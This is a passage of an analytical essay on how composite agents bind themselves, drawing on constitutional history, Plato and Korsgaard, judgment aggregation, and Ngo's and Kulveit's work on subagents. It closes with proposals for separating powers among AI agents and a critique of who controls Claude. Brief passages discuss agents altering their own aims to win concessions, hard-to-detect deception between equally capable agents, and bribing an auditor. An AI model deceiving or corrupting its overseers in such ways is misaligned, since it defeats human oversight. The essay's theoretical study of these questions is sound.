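Overall, about two thirds of the presidents who tried to stay past their term limit succeeded. If a third of those who reach the limit try, about 22% stay beyond it and 78% leave. *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits* (Ginsburg, Melton and Elkins, 2011) had likewise found that executives usually observe these limits.

When presidents tried to stay in office and failed, the main reason was popular resistance. In Burkina Faso and Paraguay, protesters set fire to the national legislature. Colombia's constitutional court was the only court that stopped a president from staying in office. A court in Niger tried and failed, and courts helped the president in 30% of the successful attempts.

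These results support the theory that citizens enforce limits by acting together, and count against relying on a court alone. The theory may also explain why amendments fail more often than court rulings. An amendment needs a public vote, so opponents know what to resist and when, whereas a court can rule before they have organised.

But presidents choose their methods, and one who controls the highest court is probably powerful in other ways. A weaker president might have less success with the same method. Presidents who expect to fail may not try at all, so the limits may restrain more presidents than just those who tried and failed. Others may leave on time because they want to retire.

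Citizens can't act together if a ruler has persuaded them that they belong to different peoples. Du Plessis, Jansen and Siebrits (2014), in *Democratisation in Africa*, describe how leaders in the Ivory Coast set "indigenous" Ivorians against people of immigrant descent, which kept a common opposition from forming. When President Laurent Gbagbo lost the 2010 election, he stayed in office with the help of the Constitutional Council, and fighting broke out.

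### Removing checks by lawful means

Presidents also use legal methods to gain power during their terms. Scheppele's *Destroying Democracy by Law* (2024) cites an estimate by Anna Lührmann and Staffan Lindberg that the law permitted 70% of major extensions of executive power since 1990. Half of those relied on a new interpretation of existing law. The exact share is uncertain because a president who quietly ignores parliament may leave no record, unlike one who relies on a new law or ruling. Scheppele's *Autocratic Legalism* recommends treating an elected leader's sustained attack on the institutions that check him as a warning sign, even if he acts lawfully.

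El Salvador removed its limit on presidential re-election in several steps. In 2021 President Nayib Bukele's party used its legislative majority to replace the judges of the constitutional chamber, a removal critics called unlawful. The new judges ruled that he could stand for a second consecutive term. Amendments had needed the approval of two successive legislatures, but in January 2025 the legislature completed a change that let a single legislature amend the constitution by a three-quarters vote. In July it used the new procedure to abolish the limit.

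The old amendment rule failed because it had no protection against a party that could win two elections in a row. After that party replaced the judges, the court didn't stop it either, which is the danger of letting one party control several branches.

Such plans can fail when legislators still have the power to refuse and a reason to do so, as they did in The Gambia. A draft constitution failed in the National Assembly there in 2025 amid disputes about presidential term limits and weaker checks on the executive.

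### England after 1688

The census of constitutions omits England, the best-known case of a government that made its promises believable. English kings had often forced their subjects to lend them money, and in 1672 Charles II stopped repaying many of his lenders. In 1688 William of Orange invaded and drove out James II, and Parliament then gave the throne to William and his wife Mary.

The economist Douglass North and the political scientist Barry Weingast argued in 1989 that this settlement made the Crown's promises to repay its debts credible. PolicyEd's *Why Do Some Democracies Survive While Others Fail?* summarises their reasoning. A ruler can win lenders' trust by behaving responsibly for long enough, or by accepting constraints that prevent him from cheating. North and Weingast thought responsible behaviour rarely lasted, because rulers who ran short of money eventually broke their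 agreements. But after 1688 the Crown had to govern with Parliament, and the judges became independent of the Crown. A king tempted to cheat also knew that the Crown's opponents had removed two kings in forty years.

In North and Weingast's figures, government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The government paid 14% on long-term loans in 1693 and 3% in the 1730s. Suppose the 3% loans were completely safe, and lenders in 1693 demanded 14% only because they might lose everything. Then those lenders put the chance of default at about 10% a year, since 0.9 × 1.14 is about 1.03.

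Their theory doesn't fit the timing well, though, because the government was still paying 14% interest five years after the revolution. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found in 2006 that rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after 1688. They attributed this partly to war and instability, and found that British rates moved with Dutch ones. In 1996 Gregory Clark found no break in returns on private capital around 1688, which suggests that private property was already fairly safe.

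The growth of the debt is better evidence for North and Weingast, because the earlier Stuart kings had struggled to raise much smaller sums. But William was fighting an expensive war with France, so he needed to borrow more than they did. Taxes also rose steeply, and lenders may have trusted the revenue more than the constitution. North and Weingast could answer that Parliament granted these taxes because it now had more control over how the king spent them.

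David Stasavage later found that the government borrowed more cheaply when the Whigs were in power. The Whigs had close ties to the government's creditors, so lenders had reason to trust them more than the rival Tories. The parliamentary veto therefore seems to have protected lenders best when their allies controlled Parliament.

### The United States before the Civil War

The American balance rule gave slaveholders this kind of veto. The free states had more people, and so more seats in the House of Representatives. But each state had two senators, so as long as there were as many slave states as free ones, senators from the slave states could block any law against slavery. In 1820 Congress kept the numbers equal by admitting Maine as a free state alongside Missouri as a slave state.

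In 1850 Congress admitted California as a free state without a slave state to match it. By 1860 there were eighteen free states and fifteen slave states. Southern states then seceded, as one would expect when the stakes of losing an election rise.

It isn't clear how much the rule itself contributed to the earlier peace. The two sides may have kept the number of states equal because they were about equally strong, and the rule may have ended because the North grew faster. In that case, the rule reflected the existing balance of power, as administrative theories of constitutions suggest. Opposition to slavery was also growing in the North and could have led to secession even if the number of states had stayed equal.

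*Self-Enforcing Constitutions* dates the return of self-enforcing democracy to the Compromise of 1877, which settled a disputed presidential election. Federal troops then stopped protecting the remaining Republican governments in the South. The compromise brought peace between white northerners and white southerners, but black southerners lost much of the protection they had gained after the Civil War.

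In the census, the American constitution has lasted without a break since 1789, even though eleven states tried to leave it and the rest fought a war to bring them back. It is also short and very hard to amend, so by the estimates of Elkins and colleagues it should have ended long ago. In the wider record, constitutions with rigid amendment rules tend to end sooner, so studying only the American one could give the false impression that such rules help a constitution last.

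## Whether a shared procedure makes many subagents one agent

When a government repays a loan that an earlier parliament took out, people say that the state has kept its promise, although officials made the payments. Ruth's case is similar. If she stops at eleven on Tuesday, either Work gave way or Health and Company forced it to. It isn't obvious what we add by saying that Ruth bound herself.

In *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant*, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard (1999) argues that a person's acts are her own when they come about through her way of making decisions, and that the same is true of a city. If a Spartan attacks an Athenian, Sparta has gone to war only if he is a soldier acting on its rulers' orders, even though the blow may be the same without them. Korsgaard finds this idea in Plato.

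### Plato's soul and city

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates argues that a gang of robbers would achieve nothing if its members cheated one another, and that a person whose parts did the same would be just as helpless. He therefore compares a just person with a well-ordered city, where rulers make the decisions, auxiliaries enforce them and defend the city, and farmers, craftsmen and merchants supply what it needs.

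Socrates finds matching parts in the soul by considering a thirsty man who refuses to drink because he judges that it would harm him. He argues that one thing can't both want and refuse the same drink at once, so appetite and reason must be separate. A third part, spirit, is the source of anger and usually sides with reason. Socrates separates it from appetite with the story of Leontius, who was angry at his own desire to stare at corpses.

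In Plato's Republic, Socrates says a man is just when each part of his soul does its own work and doesn't meddle in the work of the others. The just man sets these parts in order until he is "no longer many", in Benjamin Jowett's translation, and only then acts.

### Combat and constitution

Korsgaard contrasts two models of the mind. In the combat model, reason and passion are rival forces, and the stronger one determines what a person does. On this model, Ruth keeps typing on Tuesday night because at that moment she wants to work more than she wants a rested day. In the constitutional model, desire proposes an act, reason accepts or refuses it, and spirit carries out the decision.

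Suppose Ruth's constitution lets Health decide on exceptions. If Work proposes a late night and Health agrees, working late is Ruth's own action. If Work carries on without asking Health, the late night comes from what Korsgaard calls "some force working on or in the person".

Her argument has roughly these steps:

1. An action has an author. It belongs to the whole person, as a blush or a twitch does not.
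2. The combat model has no place for the author. If the stronger motive simply wins, Ruth is only a spectator. If she chooses between her motives, she needs a principle for choosing, which the model doesn't give her.
3. To regard the choice as her own, she must identify with the principle she uses. Otherwise it is just one more force inside her.
4. The principle must cover other cases. If Ruth's reason applied to this occasion alone, nothing would distinguish her from the desire she was acting on, and she would be a heap of unrelated impulses.
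5. By choosing on a principle and acting on it, she makes her parts work as one agent. The more completely a principle unites them, the more fully the act is hers.

The fourth step allows for exceptions. Korsgaard asks only that Ruth treat her principle as "provisionally universal", which means revising it when she meets a case it doesn't fit. If Ruth goes out for a friend's birthday on a Thursday, she must say what makes birthdays different and accept the same answer for the next one. This gives her a partial test for telling a revision from a breach. Work can still claim that this chapter is exceptional, but it must then accept every equally good chapter, and every equally good party, as an exception too.

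The same step is also the most doubtful. *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, a critical notice of Korsgaard's later book on the subject, cites Harry Frankfurt's example of a mother who concludes that she should give up her child for adoption but then can't sign the papers. She acts on her desire to keep this child and fully endorses that desire, without adopting any principle about mothers in general. Her choice still seems to count as her own.

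Even if the argument succeeds in showing whose act a late night is, it doesn't show how to prevent one. Korsgaard thinks people should accept the results of their procedures even when a particular result is bad, as they let an acquittal stand after new evidence of guilt appears, because a group without procedures can't act together. This gives Ruth's subagents a reason to have a procedure, but it gives Work much less reason to obey it on Tuesday, since one late night won't destroy it. That reason would have to come from Health's penalties or from the fear Ainslie describes, of setting a precedent.

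### Whether a bad constitution unifies too

Plato describes four bad constitutions of the soul. The timocratic soul loves honour, and it loses its unity when the right course, such as surrender, looks shameful. The oligarchic soul cares about money and suppresses expensive desires until a strong temptation overcomes its control. The democratic soul gives in to each desire as it comes, as if drawing lots, and the tyrannical soul serves a single obsession.

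Korsgaard illustrates the democratic soul with Jeremy, a student who leaves his desk to take a walk, stops at a bookshop, and then leaves the bookshop to have a beer with a friend. The noise in the bar gives him a headache, so he goes home before the beer arrives, without having studied, bought a book or drunk anything. Ruth's subagents also take turns, but her timetable is meant to keep one turn from ruining the next.

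In Korsgaard's view, timocratic, oligarchic and democratic souls hold together only while they are lucky in their circumstances. She can't say this about the tyrannical soul, whose unity doesn't depend on luck. She compares the tyrannical person to someone who organises everything around a delusion and loses touch with reality, but admits this is only a sketch. Tyranny matters most for Ruth, because a goal of finishing the manuscript at any cost could unite her in this way.

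Pauer-Studer (2017) objects in *Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action* that people who set out to do evil often plan with great care and may be thoroughly unified. Korsgaard replies that unity comes in degrees, and that a bad act is a defective action just as a leaking house is a defective house. But her fourth step seems to leave no room for degrees because, as the critical notice points out, a person either acts on some principle or is a heap of impulses.

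Pauer-Studer draws a distinction about morality that helps here. A chess player who once moves a pawn sideways has broken a rule, and her opponent will correct her. If she keeps doing it, she has stopped playing chess. Likewise, one late night breaks Ruth's constitution, but if Work ignores it every night, she no longer has one.

This explains how an agent can be partly unified, but it also allows a well-unified agent to have a bad constitution. Ruth could be a single agent in every sense Korsgaard describes even if Health got nothing. Whether her constitution is good for Health still depends on what Health would get without it.

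### Whether reason is a ruler after all

Plato's city looks like a poor model for governing without a ruler, because reason makes every decision and no other part may overrule it. By Hobbes's standard, that makes reason close to a sovereign. In Jowett's translation, Plato calls reason the "little part which rules" and supposes that it knows what is good for each part and for the whole.

Korsgaard argues that a person should follow reason because their constitution gives it the office of ruler, not because they *are* their reason. If reason's authority comes from that office, reason is subject to the constitution like the other parts of the soul. She concedes that this view fits poorly with later books of *The Republic*, where Plato compares appetite to a many-headed beast, spirit to a lion and reason to a human being. The comparison suggests that reason is the real person.

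Plato's reason also differs from a ruling goal such as finishing the book. It is supposed to have no project of its own that competes with the others, and it needs spirit to carry out its decisions. Plato tries to keep his city's rulers similarly free of competing interests. Adeimantus complains to Socrates that the guardians, the class that includes the rulers, own the city but get no land, fine houses or gold from it. A ruler with nothing to gain has less reason to take from others. But Ruth has no such subagent to appoint, because Work, Health and Company each have a project of their own.

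Appetite may also be less docile than the comparison suggests. Bobonich, in *Agency in Plato's Republic*, argues that the appetitive part can work out how to achieve its ends. If so, it can do more than submit requests. Work, for example, could learn which excuses Health usually accepts and offer only those when it proposes late nights.

Korsgaard's model doesn't require Plato's arrangement, though. A modern constitution can let a legislature decide, and Ruth could let her three subagents decide by vote. They would then jointly do what reason does in Plato's account of the soul, if their votes were coherent enough to count as one mind's decisions.

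### The discursive dilemma

*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit 2001) showed why votes may be inconsistent with one another. Suppose a publisher offers Ruth another book, and her subagents agree that she should accept if she will finish her present book by May (P) and be rested by June (Q).

| | P | Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Work** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Health** | Yes | No | No |
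| **Company** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each subagent's are consistent. Ruth would hold that she will finish by May and that she will be rested by June, but deny that both will happen. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) traces the problem to the study of court cases. Three judges may find, by majority vote on each question, that there was a valid contract, that the defendant broke it, and that he isn't liable. The problem resembles a majority cycle, but the subagents disagree about facts rather than about how to rank plans.

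List and Pettit proved that the difficulty is general. A procedure can't always give consistent and complete answers if it accepts any consistent views its members hold, gives them equal weight, and decides every proposition by the same rule, using only the votes on that proposition.

Ruth could escape the paradox by adopting a single subagent's answers, since each subagent is consistent. As with Arrow's theorem, this gives some support for having a ruler. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List 2002) shows that the paradox also disappears if the subagents can be lined up so that, on every proposition, all those who say yes stand to one side of all those who say no. If Company rejected Q as well as P, the order Work, Health, Company would meet this condition, and the majority's answers would be the same as Health's.

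### What consistency costs the members

Ruth's subagents could also vote on P and Q separately and let those results settle whether she accepts the book. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) calls this the premise-based procedure and notes that designers can set it up to guarantee consistent, complete results. Under this procedure, Ruth accepts the book, although two of her three subagents think she shouldn't. Under the conclusion-based procedure, the subagents vote only on "P and Q", so she declines. But she then has no view on P or Q and can't tell the publisher why.

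The result depends on which propositions count as premises. Logically, any two of the three majority verdicts settle the remaining question:

| Verdicts Ruth keeps | What follows |
|---|---|
| Yes to P, yes to Q | She will finish and be rested |
| Yes to P, no to "P and Q" | She won't be rested |
| Yes to Q, no to "P and Q" | She won't finish |

Whoever chooses the premises therefore has much the same power as someone who controls an agenda. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) adds that some sets of questions don't divide into premises and conclusions.

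The premise-based procedure also gives members a reason to misreport their beliefs. Health believes P but doesn't want Ruth to accept the book. If Health votes against P, it forms a majority with Company, and Ruth declines.

The procedure can even produce a decision that every subagent opposes. Suppose accepting the book also depends on a third condition, that the publisher will pay promptly, and each subagent doubts a different one of the three. Each condition then passes by two votes to one, so Ruth accepts a book that all three of her subagents think she should decline.

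Ruth might avoid some of this by asking how confident her subagents are. If yes in the original table means certainty and no means zero confidence, their average confidence is two thirds in P, two thirds in Q and one third that both are true, which is consistent. But she must still answer the publisher, and whether to take a one-in-three chance depends on what each subagent stands to gain or lose, so she would need a way to compare those gains and losses.

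### Whether consistent judgements make an agent

List and Pettit treat the gap between members' views and the group's view as a reason to take group agents seriously. They argue in *Group agency and supervenience* that a rational group's judgement on a proposition can't generally be a function of its members' judgements on that same proposition. In the example of Ruth's book, the table shows one subagent accepting "P and Q", and the premise-based procedure accepts it too. If Company instead believed P and rejected Q, the votes on "P and Q" would be the same, but the procedure would reject it because Q would fail. Her subagents' answers still fully determine Ruth's answer, but only when their answers to all the questions are taken together.

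In a sense, this also lets the whole bind itself. Suppose the subagents settle P in January and Q in February. When the offer arrives in March, Health and Company would vote it down, but the earlier verdicts already commit Ruth to accepting it. Work and Health decided one verdict and Work and Company decided the other, so no fixed group of subagents has bound the rest.

Consistency can't be enough for agency, however. A discussion club might hold consistent views on taxation and never act on them. List and Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011) requires an agent to have views about how things are, aims, and a way of turning the two into action. Members can contribute by authorising the group to represent them, or by knowingly acting for its ends. By this standard, Ruth has not become one agent if her procedure accepts the book and Health then refuses to get her out of bed.

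Consistent judgements wouldn't settle Ruth's aims either. Her subagents could agree on every fact about Thursday evening and still have circular preferences.

Some people may doubt that a group is anything beyond its members. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, asks whether groups really exist and contrasts List and Pettit's theory with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's research on how human cooperation evolved. Ruth can't choose the procedure as a single agent if following it is what makes her one. But her subagents could each adopt it for their own reasons, just as Hume's two rowers can keep in time without first forming a crew.

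One such reason is that outsiders will trade only with someone whose answers fit together. If Ruth tells the publisher that she will finish by May and be rested by June, and then declines because she doubts that both will happen, he may stop making offers. All three subagents could lose by that, so each has some reason to want consistency, even though none has to rule the others. This shared interest is much weaker than a ruling goal, because it gives them a reason to make their answers agree but doesn't determine which answer to give up.

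A shared procedure is also least stable when it overrules every subagent. The decision to take the book is then most clearly Ruth's own, since none of her three subagents would have made it. But all three would gain by setting the decision aside, and they could do so even under a rule that requires unanimity for amendments.

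## Proposals for composite agents governed by distributed checks

A committee that acts only when no member objects can't overrule all its members. John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?*, an essay on when a system counts as having consistent preferences, describes a single agent as a committee of this kind.

### Acting only when nobody objects

Wentworth describes an agent who wastes no resources even though no utility function describes her choices. If she has a pepperoni pizza, she won't swap it for a mushroom one, and if she has the mushroom pizza, she won't swap it for pepperoni. She isn't indifferent between them, because if she were, a small payment would persuade her to swap. She is an exception to an argument theorists often make, that a competent agent must maximise a single utility function because otherwise it wastes resources, for example by paying to trade in circles.

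Suppose a committee of two is choosing a pizza. One member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and each can block any change that makes it worse off. The committee will switch from plain cheese to either topping, and from either topping to both, but never from one topping to the other. Wentworth argues that a large enough committee of utility maximisers can represent any preferences over a finite number of options, as long as those preferences contain no cycles. Ruth's three subagents behaved like the pizza committee when each had a veto over her working hours.

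The idea also covers systems whose preferences depend on their history. A market, for example, generally has no utility function of its own, because what it buys depends on how past trades have distributed wealth among the traders. The vetoes needn't be formal. One reader of the essay suggested counting only the subagents strong enough to block a particular decision.

Wentworth leaves uncertainty to future research, and uncertainty exposes a weakness in the committee. Suppose Ruth gets one offer a week, equally likely to be a rush job, worth 3 to Work and −1 to Health, or a swimming weekend, worth 3 to Health and −1 to Work. If both have vetoes, one of them blocks each offer and both get 0. If they accepted every offer, each would average (3 − 1)/2, or 1 a week.

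### Markets, auctions and votes inside an agent

The AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks subagents need better procedures than giving each one a veto. His *Coalitional agency* describes an agent whose goals behave like subagents that bargain with one another. In March 2025 he extended the idea, suggesting that agents consist of competing and cooperating subagents, which themselves consist of smaller subagents.

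The usual alternative is to merge the subagents into one maximiser. The economist John Harsanyi showed that, under certain assumptions, a group that maximises utility must maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Ngo finds this too inflexible. Suppose Ruth has ten spare hours, and Work and Health each gain one unit of utility from every hour they get. If Work has a slightly larger weight, it gets all ten hours. If the weights are equal, Ruth is indifferent to how she divides the hours, so a tiny incentive could shift them all to either subagent.

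Critics replied that this wouldn't happen if extra hours became less valuable as a subagent got more of them. For example, if value grew with the square root of the hours, equal weights would give each subagent five hours, and weighting Work twice as heavily as Health would give Work eight and Health two.

Ngo has another objection that is harder to answer. Computing a weighted sum requires finding out what each subagent wants, and the subagents can lie. He therefore looks for incentive-compatible procedures, which each subagent does best by following. If Work divides the ten hours into two sets and Health picks one, Work has a reason to make the sets equally good by its own standards, and neither has to report how much it values an hour.

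For larger agents, Ngo suggests a different procedure for each kind of question:

- **Predictions:** subagents trade in a market. Suppose a share pays 1 if Ruth finishes her chapter by Friday, and its price is 0.6. A subagent that puts the chance at 0.8 expects to gain 0.2 on each share it buys, and its purchases move the price towards its own estimate.
- **Actions:** subagents bid for the right to carry out a whole plan and receive the reward it brings. A subagent that expects a reward of 5 has no reason to bid 6, so it doesn't gain by exaggerating.
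- **Aims:** subagents vote, because no later event will show which aim was correct. Ngo favours drawing one ballot at random, which avoids Arrow's theorem because the result depends on chance.

The market could still go wrong if its prices affect what Ruth does. For example, Work might knowingly overpay for shares if a high price would lead Ruth to work late.

Ngo also expects random ballots to encourage compromise. Suppose Work values an evening of writing at 10 and dinner at 0, Company values them the other way round, and both value a writing group at 6. Each has one of three ballots, and Health's vote adds nothing for either. Work and Company each expect 10/3, or about 3.33, if both vote for their favourites, but 12/3, or 4, if both vote for the writing group.

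But if Company votes for the writing group, Work expects 5.33 by voting to write. If Company votes for dinner, Work expects 3.33 by voting to write and only 2 by voting for the group. Company is in the same position, so the compromise is another prisoner's dilemma. Ngo mentions a related problem, that subagents might start with extreme demands to win larger concessions.

He conjectures that utility maximisers bargaining over how to make decisions would often settle on procedures like these. Nobody has proved this, and he describes the work as tentative.

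### Merging or keeping some power

In the discussion that followed, one critic argued that subagents should merge completely. They would reject any merger if another gave all of them more, so they should settle on one that can't be improved for everyone. Such a merger produces a single maximiser of a weighted sum of their utilities, sometimes chosen by a coin toss. In the example of the weekly offers, this maximiser would accept every offer, and Work and Health would each average 1.

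Ngo accepts that divided control can work less well than putting one party in charge. A married couple who each make some of the decisions may act inconsistently when they haven't had time to talk. They could avoid this by letting one of them decide everything while counting the other's interests, but the other would be unwise to trust the arrangement, because someone with that much power has no incentive to keep counting anyone else's interests.

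Suppose Work takes charge of Ruth's offers and promises to count Health's interests. If Work breaks the promise, it can accept the rush jobs and refuse the swimming weekends. Work then gains an average of 1.5 a week and Health loses 0.5. Health would get 0 by keeping its veto, so it should agree to the merger only if it thinks there is at least a one in three chance that Work will keep its word. Ngo thinks countries accept some of the inefficiency of democratic competition for the same reason.

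Another participant suggested a way to make the promise credible. Both sides could watch a new agent being built with a known program, then give it all their resources. Ngo replied that this helps only if they can tell the agent's aims from its program. One side could also change its own aims beforehand to get better terms. For example, Work could make itself miserable without late nights and then demand compensation. The participant answered that the other side might detect this by studying how its counterpart had developed, but Ngo doubted that agents could reliably detect deception by others as intelligent as themselves.

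Work and Health might also get the full 1 a week while keeping their vetoes. Health saves 1 now by refusing a rush job, but if both then go back to refusing everything, it loses an average of 1 in every later week. Accepting the job is worthwhile if Health values next week at least half as much as this week. The case for merging is therefore stronger when subagents are impatient.

### Choosing a leader at random

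Another critic thought that a coalition of subagents would be unstable because the subagents could draw lots for a leader. Ngo answered that a random leader is usually far worse for everyone than a good bargain. In Ruth's original deal, Work and Health would each get 2 on average if they tossed a coin for control, compared with 3 if both kept the deal.

This reply assumes that Work and Health can make the deal hold. If they can't, they get 1 each, and the coin toss is an improvement. This is a version of Hobbes's argument, with the sovereign chosen by lot. The reply also assumes that compromise creates extra value. If Work and Health are dividing ten hours and every hour is always worth 1, tossing a coin for all ten gives each of them an average of 5, the same as an equal split.

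Ngo concedes that coalitions can collapse into dictatorship, as countries sometimes do, but he argues that such countries tend to lose ground to others. A reader doubted that this would continue, because democracies have been dominant only since the eighteenth century and could lose their advantage once AI does most of the work. Ngo's argument helps Ruth less in any case, because she doesn't compete with better-governed versions of herself. The theorem that only a dictatorship is sure to survive a vote on the rules also supports the critic.

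### When joining benefits every member

In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit argues that researchers lack good mathematics for agents made of other agents. He wants a theory that treats the whole and its parts as the same kind of object. It should also describe how a whole can gain power at its parts' expense, and how an "internal dictatorship" differs from a mind whose desires trust the whole.

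Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, meet the first of these demands. They represent an agent as a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes, which stand for both what it expects and what it favours. Its welfare from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. A composite agent combines its members' probabilities by the formula

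P(o) = (1/Z) × P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × …

where the weights β add up to 1 and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A member benefits if its expected welfare is higher under the composite's probabilities than under its own.

Suppose Work and Company have equal weights and these probabilities for a free evening:

| | Writing group | Writing alone | Dinner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Work** | 0.7 | 0.299 | 0.001 |
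| **Company** | 0.7 | 0.001 | 0.299 |
| **Composite** | 0.953 | 0.0235 | 0.0235 |

Each member's expected welfare rises from −0.62 to −0.53. Multiplying the probabilities works rather like a veto, because it nearly eliminates any plan that one member considers almost impossible and leaves the plan they both favour. But if each member gave its least favoured plan a probability of 0.01 and its second choice 0.29, joining would lower each member's expected welfare from −0.65 to −0.70.

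Each member's welfare also depends on the method of combination. Averaging the probabilities in the table would reduce it to −1.47. Lee and colleagues prove that simple averaging can never benefit one member without harming another, and compare the method to choosing a dictator at random.

With only two outcomes, the multiplying rule also can't make every member gain if any two members' probabilities differ. If Work gives writing a probability of 0.8 and Company gives it 0.6, the composite gives it about 0.71, so Company gains and Work loses. With three or more outcomes, everyone can gain, but for some groups no choice of weights achieves this. When every member of a composite gains, every member of a slightly different composite gains too. A member can gain even if some of its own parts lose. For example, Health could benefit from joining while the part of it that cares about swimming loses.

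These results compare a member's welfare from joining with its welfare under its own probabilities, not with the welfare it would have if it were in charge. If Work could choose the writing group every time, its welfare would be the logarithm of 0.7, or −0.36, better than the −0.53 it gets by joining. The model also doesn't let members break the arrangement, so it doesn't show whether a composition that benefits everyone would last.

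### An attempted breach

To see what enforcement would take, suppose Work can propose changes to Ruth's nightly hours, and Health and Company can each veto them. Thrift, the subagent that watches her savings, is the auditor and checks every morning whether she kept to the plan. If the others can't agree on a change, she stops working at eleven.

A late night without permission raises Work's payoff by 1 and reduces Health's by 3 and Company's by 0.5. Health and Company can each impose a sanction that reduces Work's payoff by 0.6 and the sanctioning subagent's own payoff by 0.3.

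On Tuesday Work proposes carrying on until two. Health and Company refuse, but Work is in control at that hour and keeps typing. The next morning Thrift checks when Ruth last saved the chapter and reports the breach. Health then refuses to get her up in time for work, and Company fills her afternoon with messages. Work has gained 1 and lost 1.2, so it would have stopped at eleven if it had foreseen this.

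As with joint resistance to a ruler, neither sanction is enough alone. Company could save 0.3 by doing nothing, but if Work then stayed up every night, Company would lose 0.5 each night. Company does better by acting if it values the next night at least 37.5% as much as the present one.

Work could instead try to bribe Company, but it could offer at most 0.4 a night because it would still face Health's sanction. Company would refuse, since it loses 0.5 from a late night. Thrift, the auditor, is a better target. If Thrift stays silent, Work escapes both sanctions, so it can offer up to 1, and Thrift doesn't mind late nights. Somebody must therefore police the auditor, perhaps Health, which can check the file itself.

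The design works under these conditions:

- The default protects the veto holders if they can't agree with Work.
- The auditor is accurate enough. With no false alarms, Thrift must catch at least five breaches in six. If it also wrongly accuses Work on one honest night in ten, it must catch at least fourteen in fifteen.
- Each veto holder loses more from a breach than Work can pay for its silence, and cares enough about later nights to impose its sanction.
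- The auditor loses at least 1 by hiding a breach.
- Work can't change the rules, the auditor or the other subagents without the consent of both veto holders.

### How minds differ from states

The last condition is especially hard to meet inside one mind. A government can censor newspapers and change what schools teach, but a subagent may be able to alter another's aims much more directly. If Work kept Ruth away from the pool for a year, she might stop missing it. Health would then still have its veto but little reason to use it. *Coalitional agency* acknowledges that subagents would struggle to trust a reorganisation imposed from above, and suggests giving them clearly separate responsibilities.

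The same power could also make promises more credible, through a kind of guarantee that few politicians can offer. If Work could reduce its own gain from a late night to 0.5, and the others could verify the change, Health's sanction alone would deter Work.

Subagents also can't leave, whereas citizens can sometimes emigrate and regions can secede. If Health could leave Ruth and get 2 elsewhere, Work would have to offer it at least 2 to stay. Without that option, Health has only the power it holds inside her. But Work can't leave either, so each can expect to deal with the other for the rest of Ruth's life, which makes their threats more effective.

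Subagents may also grow at different rates. Suppose Work gets better at using late nights, so its gain from each one rises from 1 by 5% a week. After four weeks the gain is about 1.22, and sanctions worth 1.2 no longer deter it. The balance of power in a state can shift too, but states usually have more time to respond.

Ngo hopes that subagents can keep influence they secured early on, just as people's childhood goals still affect them as adults. He suggests that an agent that breaks its past self's promises can't expect its future self to keep the ones it makes now. This gives Work a good reason to honour old promises if it might one day need the same protection, but a weaker reason if it expects to keep growing.

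The comparison with states fails altogether if the parts aren't agents. Critics of Ngo point out that a simple chess program can pursue a goal without any subagents, and another sceptic doubts that several agents are a good model of a human mind. Kulveit's practical test is whether treating something as an agent helps to predict what it does. If Health is only a tendency to feel tired after midnight, it can't foresee a penalty or threaten one. It can't take a bribe either, so it might enforce Ruth's bedtime more reliably than an agent would, unless Work counters the tiredness with coffee.

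The whole may not be an agent either. A review of Kulveit's essay suggests that a group has a collective intention only if some belief and goal would make its members' joint choice the single best one. Suppose Work and Company each toss a coin to choose between two plans. Each may have a reason to toss, but no goal for the pair would make two coin tosses better than every definite choice. By this test, they have no collective intention.

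### Separate powers in AI systems

Two papers from 2026 propose dividing powers among AI agents. In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, Ruan (2026) objects to letting the same agent plan a task, carry it out and judge the result. Ruan assigns these jobs to separate branches. Smart contracts (programs that run automatically on a blockchain), secure hardware and an adjudicating body would enforce the division.

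In Ruan and Zhang's *AgentCity* (2026), AI agents write the operating rules as smart contracts, ordinary software carries them out, and humans settle disputes and answer for the agents they own. Only humans can change the foundational contracts. The design also relies on most owners being reasonable. In both papers, enforcement comes largely from outside the agents, as it did when Ruth's brother kept her password. The designs may still be useful, but they don't show that subagents would uphold a constitution for their own reasons.

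*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends its AI model Claude to have. In *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), the political economist Andy Hall objects to calling this document a constitution, because Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces it and can rewrite it at will, with no separation of powers and no outside enforcement. He compares this to the rule of Frederick the Great, whose enlightened values didn't bind his successors. Hall's criticism is about who controls Claude, and Anthropic could meet all of his demands without creating any checks among the parts of Claude itself.

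As a first step, Hall proposes an outside board of five to seven members with access to the company's safety evaluations and internal deliberations. The board could delay a model's release by 90 days for an independent review, by its own vote or after a petition from employees. This resembles the compulsory delay that Waldron preferred over letting an old majority bind a new one.

Hall argues that accepting such limits could earn a company trust and attract researchers, citing England after 1688. If England's experience is a guide, these benefits might take decades to appear.
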